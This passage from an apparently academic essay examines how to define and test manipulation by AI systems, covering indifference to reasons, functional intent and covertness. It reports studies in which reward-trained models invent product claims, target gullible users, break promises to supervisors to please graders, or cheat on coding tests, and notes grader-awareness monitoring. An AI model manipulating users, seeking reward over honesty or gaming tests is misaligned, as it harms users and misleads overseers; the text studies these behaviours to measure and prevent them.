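Or people who say an algorithm manipulates them might be speaking loosely but usefully, and mean that somebody behind it is manipulating them. The Cardiff University article tests this reading on an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns.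 Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. Some of the horrified viewers may even buy a gun. Something seems to have manipulated them, but the engineer expected the algorithm to match people with things they already liked, so saying that the algorithm manipulated them isn't a loose way of saying that she did.

Pepp and colleagues prefer to improve the concept of manipulation so that a machine without a mind can manipulate people in the full sense. They argue on practical grounds that algorithms that seem manipulative threaten people's autonomy and well-being, and that people want to prevent this and know who is responsible for it. If the algorithm itself can be the manipulator, people don't need to establish what a particular engineer intended, and can instead ask whether the company took enough care before releasing a system that might manipulate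 people.

Michael Klenk, whose idea of non-accidental influence came up earlier, discusses this way of choosing definitions in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024). He allows that calling an application manipulative could have good effects, such as bringing it under public scrutiny or regulation, but he thinks it is unresolved how far such effects should outweigh fidelity to the ordinary concept. He also doubts that developers should simply adopt whatever users call manipulation, because an AI system might change users' views until they accepted tricks as a legitimate form of persuasion.

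### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition also concerns the explanation of an influence, but it turns on something missing from that explanation. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives two conditions for manipulative action:

- the manipulator aims for the target to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about;
- the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

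A car salesman who mentions a buyer's envious colleagues may believe that she has good reasons to buy the car. Klenk considers the remark manipulative because the salesman would have made it even if it revealed none of those reasons to her. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because "carelessness" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan in great detail (Klenk 2024, *Rethinking Manipulation*).

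"Aims" and "disregards" describe states of mind, and the early version of the definition explicitly relies on intentions. Klenk's later work replaces these with functions. A thing's function is what it is there to do, and it can explain why the thing is there even if nobody intended the effect. For example, the function of a "roach motel", a website design that makes subscriptions very hard to cancel, is to keep customers paying. A company could have adopted the design through automated testing of its pages, without anyone choosing it.

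In these terms, influence is manipulative if it has the function of affecting people and if revealing reasons to them does not explain the choice of method. According to Klenk, YouTube's recommender system is manipulative in this sense because it selects videos without regard to whether they give anyone a reason to watch them.

This definition covers more than the one Pepp and colleagues have in mind. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is manipulating the voters. Her arguments also meet the explanation condition, since she uses them for their effect. But they don't bypass or impair anyone's reasoning, so an account that requires an objectionable influence would not count this as manipulation.

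The same goes for a shop's chatbot that describes a warranty accurately because accurate descriptions happen to sell best. Its replies might be identical to those of a chatbot trained to inform customers. Klenk accepts that such cases can't be settled from a transcript. The sentence "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and he doubts that software could tell which from the wording alone.

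Critics can object that the definition makes much of ordinary commerce manipulative, since sellers rarely set out to show buyers what reasons they have. Klenk agrees, but replies that manipulation need not be wrong. Parents, for instance, often get small children to do things by whatever means work, because the children can't yet follow the reasons. This position is consistent but not much use to an assessor. Someone who reads that a chatbot manipulated its customers in 40% of conversations will take this as a criticism, so an assessor who counted honest sales talk would mislead them.

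Klenk also worries that his view might imply that every generative AI system is manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he suggests that machines that don't understand causes, let alone reasons, may be incapable of aiming to reveal reasons to anyone. The functional version lets him avoid this conclusion. If a developer rewards a medical chatbot when patients can afterwards explain their options correctly, then revealing reasons is part of the function of its explanations, whether or not the chatbot understands those reasons as a doctor would. A chatbot rewarded only for thumbs-ups lacks this function, even if many of its replies are informative.

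### Turning the condition into a test

If a behaviour occurs because of its influence, changing the influence should change the behaviour. An assessor with access to a model's training can test this by removing the reward for influencing people, or by keeping the reward and varying whether a particular tactic earns it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made the first sort of comparison with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their sales experiment, a model wrote competing pitches for electronics from their Amazon descriptions. Another model, playing 20 customers with different personalities, chose between the pitches, and training reinforced the pitch most of them preferred. In a second version, the model was also trained to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou ran similar experiments with election statements and social media posts. Because they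 kept the original models, they could see what each one did without the reward.

One original pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After the second kind of training, the pitch praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the description contained nothing about silicone. Overall, Qwen misrepresented products in 0.91% of its pitches before training on customers' choices and in 1.43% afterwards. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that El and Zou examined. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% of posts to 5.53% after the second kind of training.

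Such a comparison shows what training did, but not that the model learned the behaviour *because* it influenced people. The training that raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate by more than half hardly made it more persuasive, as it won only 50.08% of sales contests against the version from before that training. Its false claims may have been a by-product of some other change in style. To find out, an assessor could train another copy for just as long on pitches chosen at random. If that copy made as many false claims, their effect on customers would not explain them.

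Varying whether a tactic works gives more direct evidence. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, encouraging bad habits worked only on the gameable users, and the trained chatbot targeted them. The chatbot might still have learned this targeting from its original training text, where flatterers perhaps seek out gullible people. The follow-up with red and blue makes that unlikely, because it is hard to see how the chatbot could have learned to use such a clue except from the ratings.

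An assessor can also change what the model believes about the reward without changing the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from a training run without safety training. They were studying cheating and honesty, but an assessor could apply the method to manipulation. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leaders as preferring honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

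| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leaders' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards unless the developers' wishes and the grader's rewards conflict, so an observer can distinguish the models only by creating such a conflict.

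To adapt the method to the companion chatbot, an assessor could train one copy on documents about graders who reward long conversations and another on documents about graders who reward letting people go to bed. If only the first copy told the woman that it would be lonely, the line would depend on what the chatbot believed about the effect of keeping her there. Putting the same information in the prompt would take less work. But Højmark and colleagues avoided this because the model might not believe an implausible claim, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the tester wanted.

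The documents can have side effects. Both copies of the early version broke their promises less often than the same model had before reading any of the documents, probably because all of them discussed honesty. An assessor should therefore compare the two copies with each other, not with the original.

### Applying the test to the invented fact

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a medical chatbot from the same starting point, rewarding only one of them for high user ratings, and then asks each copy 1,000 questions about medicines. If each invents 20 side effects, the ratings made no difference. On this evidence, the side effect that the patient read about is an error rather than manipulation, however much it harms him.

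Suppose the copy with ratings invents 60 and the other still invents 20. Perhaps people give higher ratings to answers that sound expert and specific. To check, the developer could train another copy with raters who look up each answer in the leaflet that comes with the medicine, so that inventions no longer please them. If this copy invents only 20, the extra 40 probably occurred because of their effect on people.

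As with the benefit clause, the verdict depends on which response the assessor is judging. These inventions meet the explanation condition for the high ratings but not for the patient's decision to stop taking his medicine. The developer also cannot tell whether the invention this patient read was one of the 40 or one of the 20. Because the test compares rates, it can show that ratings made the chatbot invent more side effects, but not what caused any single reply.

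Klenk suggests instead comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced in the same situation if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A discrepancy would be a sign of indifference. An assessor could ask the chatbot for a reply that gives the patient the best available grounds for a decision. If the invented side effect appeared there too, the chatbot was probably just mistaken. If it disappeared, something other than informing the patient had shaped the first reply. Outsiders could run this test because it needs no retraining, but a chatbot that can't produce the better reply on request would look less manipulative than it is.

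### What makes the test hard

Behaviour that a model has copied from people is the most awkward case. If the companion chatbot learned its line about loneliness from romantic novels, removing a reward for long conversations would not change the line, and the test would suggest that influence has nothing to do with it. But influence may still be an indirect cause. People tell a departing lover how lonely they will be partly because it sometimes makes the lover stay, and the chatbot would have learned the line from novels that depict this.

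Whether such a history satisfies the explanation condition depends on how far back an explanation can go. If there is no limit, the chatbot manipulates the woman, which fits the judgement that its line is not an accident. But setting no limit gives odd results in other cases. Suppose a model quotes an old cigarette slogan in a history lesson, and a pupil finds it so glamorous that she takes up smoking. The slogan was in the training data because it once sold cigarettes to people like her, so the model would count as having manipulated her by answering a question about history.

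A stricter reading would look at when the model itself uses the tactic. If a chatbot mentions loneliness mainly to people who are about to leave, and drops the subject when guilt has no chance of keeping them, its use of the tactic depends on whether the tactic is likely to work. This isn't true of a model that quotes slogans only when someone asks about them. But a model can copy people's timing along with their words, so even this pattern wouldn't show that its developers had rewarded it for influencing anyone.

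In practice, copying and reward are hard to separate. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of language models' sycophancy comes from training with rewards and how much from the text they learned from. El and Zou's models made false claims about products before any customer had chosen between their pitches.

Behaviour can also outlast its cause. If a developer stops rewarding engagement after a chatbot has been trained, the chatbot will keep behaving as it did before. To remove the reward's effect, the developer has to go back to a version from before the reward was introduced and train it again without the reward. A tactic can also spread to situations where it isn't rewarded. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour their chatbots learned with one topic consistently carried over to others, and often to quite different settings. If a chatbot flatters someone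 who dislikes flattery, an assessor therefore can't rule out that it does so partly because of flattery's effect on other people.

The method of changing a model's beliefs has a related limitation, because it detects only models that take their grader into account. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reliably do what earns a reward without having any concept of reward. A chatbot might have learned to make people feel guilty in this way, as a dog learns to beg. Changing its beliefs about graders wouldn't affect the habit, even though the reward would still explain it. If an assessor found no difference between the two copies, they could therefore rule out that the chatbot was calculating how to satisfy its grader, but it might still be manipulative.

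All of this favours developers over outsiders, who usually can't retrain a model or compare it with earlier versions. Outsiders can still write conversations in which a tactic would work on one user and fail on another, and check whether the model behaves differently. But the red and blue experiment shows that the clue that triggers a tactic can be arbitrary, and someone who doesn't know what the training conversations looked like may never find it.

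### Graff's objection

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that manipulation is the wrong concept for much of what worries people about algorithms. His example is Alice, who opens a social media site called Sharely one evening and sees photographs of her friends at parties. She has been spending her evenings at home and begins to feel dissatisfied. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. Sharely's algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click on concert advertisements after seeing photographs like these, especially in the evening.

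Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or an attitude, and Graff finds neither that can be relied on here. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions of their own, and companies control their public statements so tightly that these are poor evidence of any. Nys and Engelen, for example, find a manipulative state of mind in Google's advice to app developers on maximising revenue, but Graff objects that the advice leaves open what kinds of influence Google has in mind. Individual employees may not have the required intention or attitude either, because a harm can be foreseeable for the company as a whole even when no single person in it could have foreseen it. Graff also doesn't want to base a case for regulation on the claim that the algorithm has intentions, because that claim is so controversial.

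Graff agrees that the explanation condition gives the right answer about Alice. He imagines her friend Brandon inviting her to the concert at the same moment, when she is too insecure to think clearly. Brandon would have sent the same message anyway, so her insecurity doesn't explain it, whereas the effect of insecurity on people like Alice does explain the order of posts on Sharely. But Graff objects that explanations are often unavailable for the outputs of deep neural networks, which such sites use, and that a company shouldn't escape criticism just because nobody can say how its algorithm works.

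He proposes to ask about risk instead. On his *autonomy risk view*, online influence that predictably endangers people's autonomy is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can prove that it gave a particular person cancer. He takes autonomy to require that people can act on considerations that really count in favour of what they do, and that these considerations fit their wider commitments. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Each concert might be worth going to, but if Sharely targets her at a weak moment night after night, she will never learn French, and the reasons she acts on will be less and less her own.

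Graff thinks algorithms are especially dangerous in this respect because they can detect passing moods and have no moral limits on when they exploit them. He cites a Facebook document, leaked to *The Australian* in 2017, according to which the company could work out when teenagers felt anxious, useless or overwhelmed. Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

Pepp and colleagues can reply that Graff's search for an intention counts against accounts they have already abandoned. His point about opaque networks does apply to their account, but they require only a coarse explanation. A person can know why Alice saw party photographs before an advertisement without tracing a signal through a neural network. Graff himself explains that the algorithm had learned what makes people like her click. Developers can support such an explanation with training records and experiments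 like those above, without understanding the network's inner workings. Graff's point is stronger against claims about a single output, because even a developer with every record may be unable to say why the system showed a patient a particular false sentence.

Klenk can answer in a similar way. Sharely's designers reward the algorithm for the time users spend on the site and their clicks on advertisements, so the function of its choice of posts is to produce those, not to reveal reasons to Alice. He can say this without deciding whether the company, its staff or its software intended anything. Graff could still prefer his own view for regulation, because it depends only on what a company should have foreseen, which a regulator can judge before anyone has been harmed.

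But Graff's view doesn't separate manipulation from error, nor does he intend it to, since he takes no position on whether the influence he condemns is manipulation. A developer who releases a medical chatbot knowing that it sometimes invents side effects exposes patients to falsehoods that look like reasons. This is a predictable and avoidable risk to their autonomy, so Graff would have to condemn the invented side effect along with Alice's timeline. A regulator might welcome this, because patients need protection either way. An assessor who has to report how often the chatbot manipulates people would still need something like the explanation condition to exclude honest mistakes.

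## Intent defined by how a system chooses

The explanation condition excludes accidents without mentioning intent, whereas the main rival approach keeps intent but defines it so that software can have it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They want this definition, a form of functional intent, to pick out systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate people. It would exclude a system that never acts on its incentive and one that manipulates somebody once by chance.

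This definition depends heavily on what "can understand it as" means. A chess program that searches through possible moves is clearly planning, but it is less clear what planning would mean for a chatbot answering a goodbye. Two older papers give more exact definitions.

### If the outcome no longer depended on the reply

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent separately for actions and outcomes. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to turn out better. "Better" here means higher expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

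Suppose the companion chatbot has two possible replies to the woman who is going to bed. A plain goodbye has a 30% chance of keeping her in the conversation, and a guilt-inducing reply has a 55% chance. If the chatbot assigns a utility of 1 to her staying and 0 to her leaving, the expected utilities are 0.30 and 0.55. The guilt-inducing reply has the higher expected utility, so it is an intended action. But the reply has many effects, such as making her tired the next day, and we don't yet know which of them the chatbot intended.

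To find out, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that the outcome no longer depends on the choice. Whatever the chatbot writes, the woman will stay or leave as she would have after the guilt-inducing reply. The plain goodbye is then worth 0.55 as well. The chatbot no longer has any reason to prefer the guilt-inducing reply, so the purpose of that reply was to keep her.

The result changes if the chatbot gains something else from the reply. Suppose it gets 0.10 for sounding like a romantic novel, and only the guilt-inducing reply sounds like one.

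| What the chatbot gains from | Guilt-inducing reply | Plain goodbye | Plain goodbye, if her staying didn't depend on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her staying | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Sounding like a novel | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

In the second row, the chatbot still prefers the guilt-inducing reply when her staying doesn't depend on it, so it wasn't trying to keep her. In the third row it also prefers that reply, by 0.65 to 0.55, although here it does care whether she stays. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such cases by holding several outcomes constant at once, provided that each is needed. If the plain goodbye brought both the same chance of her staying and the 0.10 for style, it would be worth 0.65, as much as the guilt-inducing reply. With only the style bonus it would be worth 0.40, and with only the chance of her staying, 0.55. Both outcomes are needed to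 match the guilt-inducing reply, so the chatbot intends both. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if either one were going to die anyway, so testing one outcome at a time would wrongly imply that he intended neither death.

The answer also depends on which variables the assessor includes in the model. Guilt may be what keeps the woman talking. In that case, she would be just as likely to stay after a plain goodbye if she were going to feel guilty anyway, so the chatbot intends her guilt as well as her staying. An assessor who left guilt out of the model would find only an intention to keep her talking. That does not amount to an intention to manipulate her, since a chatbot that offered her an interesting story might share it.

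In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) go from the outcomes an agent wants to affect to the particular result it intends. Suppose a recommender system's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest viewing figures. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends her to keep watching only when she has fallen asleep, which it cannot influence. Ward and colleagues instead count a result as intended only in circumstances where the system's choice causes it.

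In the farewell example, assume that the guilt-inducing reply never makes the woman leave when she would have stayed after a plain goodbye. She stays after either reply on 30% of evenings, stays only after the guilt-inducing reply on 25%, and leaves after either reply on 45%. The chatbot intentionally keeps her on the 25%, which is slightly under half of the 55% of evenings on which she stays after the guilt-inducing reply.

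### Ashton's four conditions

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. In his definition, a system directly intends a result of its action if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe or infer the result;
- by its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result;
- it aims at the result.

Carroll and colleagues summarise Ashton's last condition as the result being beneficial to the system. Ashton's own wording requires the system to aim at the result, either explicitly or implicitly. An aim is explicit if the system desires the result, and implicit if the system had alternatives that it expected to make the result less likely. He defends the implicit version by pointing out that courts can't directly observe what a defendant was thinking. If someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, it is reasonable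 to infer that he meant harm.

Speech is a harder case. A chatbot that expects the guilt-inducing reply to keep the woman 55% of the time, and a plain goodbye 30%, has an implicit aim of keeping her even if it cares only about sounding like a novel. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test finds no intent to keep her. Ashton's condition would also cover a medical chatbot that truthfully warns a patient about a side effect, if it foresees that the warning will make him less likely to take the drug. Read literally, implicit aim counts many results that a system merely foresees as intended.

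Under Ashton's approach, intent doesn't require success, which is a clear advantage for assessors. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Similarly, a scam message can count as an attempt to frighten the pensioner even if she deletes it, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition applies only if she responds.

### The dilemma about including intent

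Carroll and colleagues point out that assessors have no agreed way to measure intent, but that a definition of manipulation without it may include accidents. For example, a chatbot trying things at random in training might once make a covert, harmful remark and be rewarded for it. Ashton similarly doubts that a system exploring at random intends the results of its actions, since it acts to find out what they will be.

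The second problem is less serious than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues consider removing intent without replacing it. The explanation condition would exclude the random remark, because the remark's effect on people did not help produce it. If training then rewarded the remark and the chatbot began repeating it, the repeated remarks would meet the condition. Assessors also usually test a finished model over many conversations, so a single accident would barely change the count.

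The field did have the first problem in 2023. Carroll and colleagues could point to a few promising ideas, such as checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to maintain its influence when circumstances change. Researchers have since tried such tests.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Ward and colleagues turned the idea of holding an outcome constant into an experiment. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system behaves differently. If it does, the outcome was part of what the system intended. The tester doesn't need to know the system's goals or see how it works internally.

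One of their examples comes from earlier studies of CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Developers rewarded an agent for getting the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. By this test, getting the coin was not the agent's reason for going to the end, though an assessor who looked only at the rewards would have concluded that it was.

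Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. They told the model to make a user say "banana", and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice. If the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 kept steering the user towards the banana. This is a small example of goal-only prompting, since they didn't tell GPT-4 how to influence the user.

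In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence, which was meant to guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, also changed how GPT-4 understood the request or what it prioritised.

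This would be a problem in the farewell. If the woman says she is staying up and the chatbot doesn't mention loneliness, that proves little, because a chatbot imitating novels would also have no reason to beg someone to stay who isn't leaving. A better comparison keeps the goodbye but makes the reply unable to keep her there, for example because a timer on her phone is about to close the app. A chatbot trying to keep her would then have no reason to make her feel guilty, while one imitating novels would have as much reason to mention loneliness as before. Even then, a chatbot trying to keep her might mention it out of habit, or because it doesn't believe the timer will close the app. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test is guaranteed to match their definition only for a system that always responds optimally to changed circumstances and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

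Lawyers have long inferred intent from conduct. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts treat persistence and adaptation as signs of purpose, and already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. In one of their experiments, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build server software and then sabotaged its work with missing components, file errors and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, the agent never switched objectives and almost never just repeated a failed command.

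That shows persistence towards an assigned goal, in a task with nobody to manipulate. An assessor could adapt the design by having a simulated customer repeatedly refuse an extended warranty, to see whether the shop's chatbot changes tactics. Gervais and Nay contrast their view with that of the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. On Ayres and Balkin's view, courts can either ascribe an intention to such a program or judge its behaviour by a standard such as reasonableness.

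### Testing what a model believes about its reward

The experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI alignment blog, July 2026) comes closer to Carroll and colleagues' definition. It tests whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about an objective, in this case a high score from its grader. The broken promises described earlier were its most striking result, but most of the tests concerned coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Neither choice is better, so a model has little reason to change its style except to please someone.

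The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders). Documents describing only one party's preference didn't work. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law favoured a certain style and reasoned that the leaders must favour it too. The final design therefore sets two parties' preferences against each other. This design identified the right party in most cases, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks.

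Højmark and colleagues next compared four versions of o3 from a single training run. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader on average when its preferences conflicted with those of users, leaders or EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The method also detected models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

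The method is progress on measurement because the researchers checked it against models whose aims they knew. A negative result is still hard to interpret. If a model's behaviour doesn't change, its choices may not depend on its grader, or it may not have learned what the documents say.

The experiment doesn't show that any model manipulates people. It had no human targets, and nobody measured whether a model chose words for their effect on a listener. In an online discussion of the study, Højmark and colleagues said the technique could be used to study sycophancy, but that they had not explored much how well it generalizes. They also warned that a model may reason about graders when it writes code and rely on habits of pleasing users when it chats, so results from one setting may not hold in the other.

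Even a version of the experiment with companion chatbots might not settle the main question. A chatbot might call itself lonely because it believes that graders like affectionate language, whether or not the woman stays. It would then be seeking reward without trying to influence her. An assessor would have to combine the two methods, first changing what the chatbot believes about its grader and then checking whether it stops calling itself lonely when saying so can't make her stay.

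Evidence from inside models could eventually help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. For manipulation, the relevant representation would be of the person targeted, such as an expectation that a sentence will make them feel guilty.

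### What intent adds

Finding functional intent is useful mainly because it helps predict what a system will do next. Suppose the shop's chatbot that invents a shortage of warranties chooses its words for their effect on sales. It should then press customers harder when they hesitate and stop once they have paid. A filter that blocks "only three left" will probably lead it to another tactic, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot. The developer therefore needs to change the chatbot's goal. If it merely copied the line from old advertisements, the filter may be enough, or the developer can change its training text.

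But the same evidence does little to show whether the influence is manipulative. A model that frightens a smoker at his own request may also try a second story if the first has no effect. Functional intent, like an incentive, can't distinguish this case from the sales pressure without some further condition.

### What an intent requirement would miss

A definition that required functional intent would rightly exclude the invented side effect in the patient's case, provided that the model would have stated it whatever he was going to decide. But it would also exclude a chatbot that tells every departing user how lonely it will be, out of a habit it learned from novels. That chatbot could make thousands of people feel guilty every night without planning anything. The definition would also exclude a habit left over from training on approval, if the chatbot keeps using it where it can no longer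 have any effect.

Another gap is gradual change in what people want. Ward and colleagues point out in their essay on causal models that if manipulation means intentional and covert influence, a recommender that changes its users' preferences only as a side effect is not manipulative. Some people would accept that this is a different problem from manipulation, but a finding of "no intent" does not mean that users are unaffected.

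Requiring intent also poses a practical problem, because intent is so hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who says that most American laws against deceptive trading don't require it for this reason, though courts still treat proven intent as key evidence. Assessors could likewise report functional intent where they find it, without requiring it to count a case.

This matters for directed manipulation, as the instructed scam shows. When a user orders a model to write a frightening message to a pensioner, the model might write it even if she were going to send the money anyway, because its task is to write the message. If so, the model doesn't intend her to pay, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. If the user instead tells the model to get the money by any means that works, it will presumably stop once she has paid, which suggests that it did intend the payment.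 The pensioner could receive the same message in both cases, but an assessor who required the model itself to intend her payment would count only the second as manipulation.

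## Definitions based on covertness

Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of the influence, its method or its aim. It is central to the definition by Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation is hidden influence. Covertness can separate two cases that incentives and functional intent can't. The smoker who asks a model to frighten him into quitting knows what it is doing to him and why, whereas the customer who reads that only three warranties are left doesn't know that the chatbot made up the shortage.

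### Hidden influence and autonomy

Susser and colleagues consider an influence hidden if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. An influence that the target misses only because they weren't paying attention is therefore not hidden.

The argument for these definitions starts from the fact that people are under some influence all the time. Friends recommend films and shops hold sales, but few people feel manipulated by this, because they can take such influences into account. Someone who knows that a salesman earns commission can discount his enthusiasm, but people can't discount an influence they don't know about. Coercion, like persuasion, is open. A person who gives in to a threat may hate the choice but understands it, whereas someone who discovers that he was manipulated realises that he didn't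 understand his own motives at the time.

Susser and colleagues think this threatens autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one recognises and endorses. Hidden influence can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen and make them act for reasons that aren't really their own. The customer, who may have wanted only a cheap laptop, leaves with a warranty he bought because of a shortage that never existed.

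On this view, covert influence does harm even when the result is good. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and suddenly finds it gone. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Likewise, someone secretly steered into eating well gets healthier but no longer understands why he acts as he does. They allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify covert influence.

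*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, objects that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If this is right, an assessor who found hidden influence would need further evidence to report a loss of autonomy. The objection does not settle whether hidden influence is manipulation.

### What remains without "intentionally"

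Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation implies intent through two words, "intentionally" and "targeting". Without both words, it defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits a vulnerability.

This definition covers too much. Suppose a model lists three hotels alphabetically, and travellers tend to book the first one. Most don't realise that the order affected them, and favouring the first item on a list is a common bias, but few people would say the model manipulated them. The patient who reads about an invented side effect is also unaware of what is really influencing him, and he is vulnerable because he can't easily judge medical claims. Klenk notes that a definition based only on hiddenness allows for unintentional manipulation of this kind, which he thinks is a mistake.

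The explanation condition can exclude both cases. The hotels are in alphabetical order for reasons that have nothing to do with travellers' biases.

Susser and colleagues accept that people call some quite open guilt trips and temptations manipulative, but suspect that the manipulator in such cases has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They describe attempted covertness as central to manipulation, although strictly the attempt succeeds only if the target is unaware. An intent-free definition can't defend the covertness requirement this way, because an attempt is something one does on purpose.

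One substitute for intent would be to ask whether a tactic depends on concealment. The claim about three remaining warranties would be much less persuasive if the customer knew the truth, whether or not the chatbot was trying to hide it. An assessor could test this by telling some customers the truth and comparing their purchases with those of the others.

### Four things that can be hidden

A person can know about one part of an influence and not another. Susser and colleagues point out that telling people they are targets of manipulation isn't enough to neutralise it, because they would also need to know who the manipulator is, what strategies they are using and why. An assessor can therefore ask four things about what the target knows:

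- whether something is influencing him at all;
- what tactic it uses;
- what goal the influence serves;
- who set that goal.

In the case of the sales goal, the customer probably knows that a shop's chatbot may try to influence what he buys. He doesn't know the tactic, because even if he knows that shops use scarcity to hurry people, he believes that this shortage is real. Whether he knows the goal depends on how the shop presents the chatbot. If the shop calls it a sales assistant, he can guess the goal, but if it offers to help him find the right laptop, he may take the remark about warranties for neutral advice. He would probably be right to think that the shop had set the goal, but wrong to conclude that it had told the chatbot to lie.

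Suppose the shop adds a label disclosing that it has instructed the chatbot to sell extended warranties. The customer now knows about the influence, the goal and who set it, but the false shortage still works. If manipulation required all four things to be hidden, the chatbot would no longer count as manipulative. Requiring only one would make nearly every product manipulative, since users seldom know exactly who decided what a system should pursue. The assessor therefore has to determine which piece of knowledge would have changed the target's response.

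In the instructed scam, the hidden fact could be who set the goal. The pensioner knows that someone wants her to move her savings, but she may think it is her bank. In the farewell, nobody gave the companion chatbot a goal, so there may be no one whose identity is hidden. A definition that required the manipulator's identity to be hidden would therefore handle unprompted manipulation badly.

A tactic can also be hidden in an advertisement that is otherwise open. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. Readers can see who is advertising and what he offers, but not why the advertisement has reached them at that moment.

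### Awareness and assent

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They think manipulation probably requires some covertness. They argue that when a person is aware of the influence, it is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't, so it isn't manipulation in either case.

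This gives a sensible result for the requested push, because the smoker knows what the model is doing and has asked for it. The claim about coercion is less convincing. Suppose the woman who is going to bed recognises her companion chatbot's line about loneliness as a guilt trip. It irritates her, but she feels bad and stays for another ten minutes. She hasn't assented to the pressure, but she hasn't been coerced either, because she could have closed the app and felt only a little guilt. The argument doesn't account for influence that people recognise, dislike and give in to anyway.

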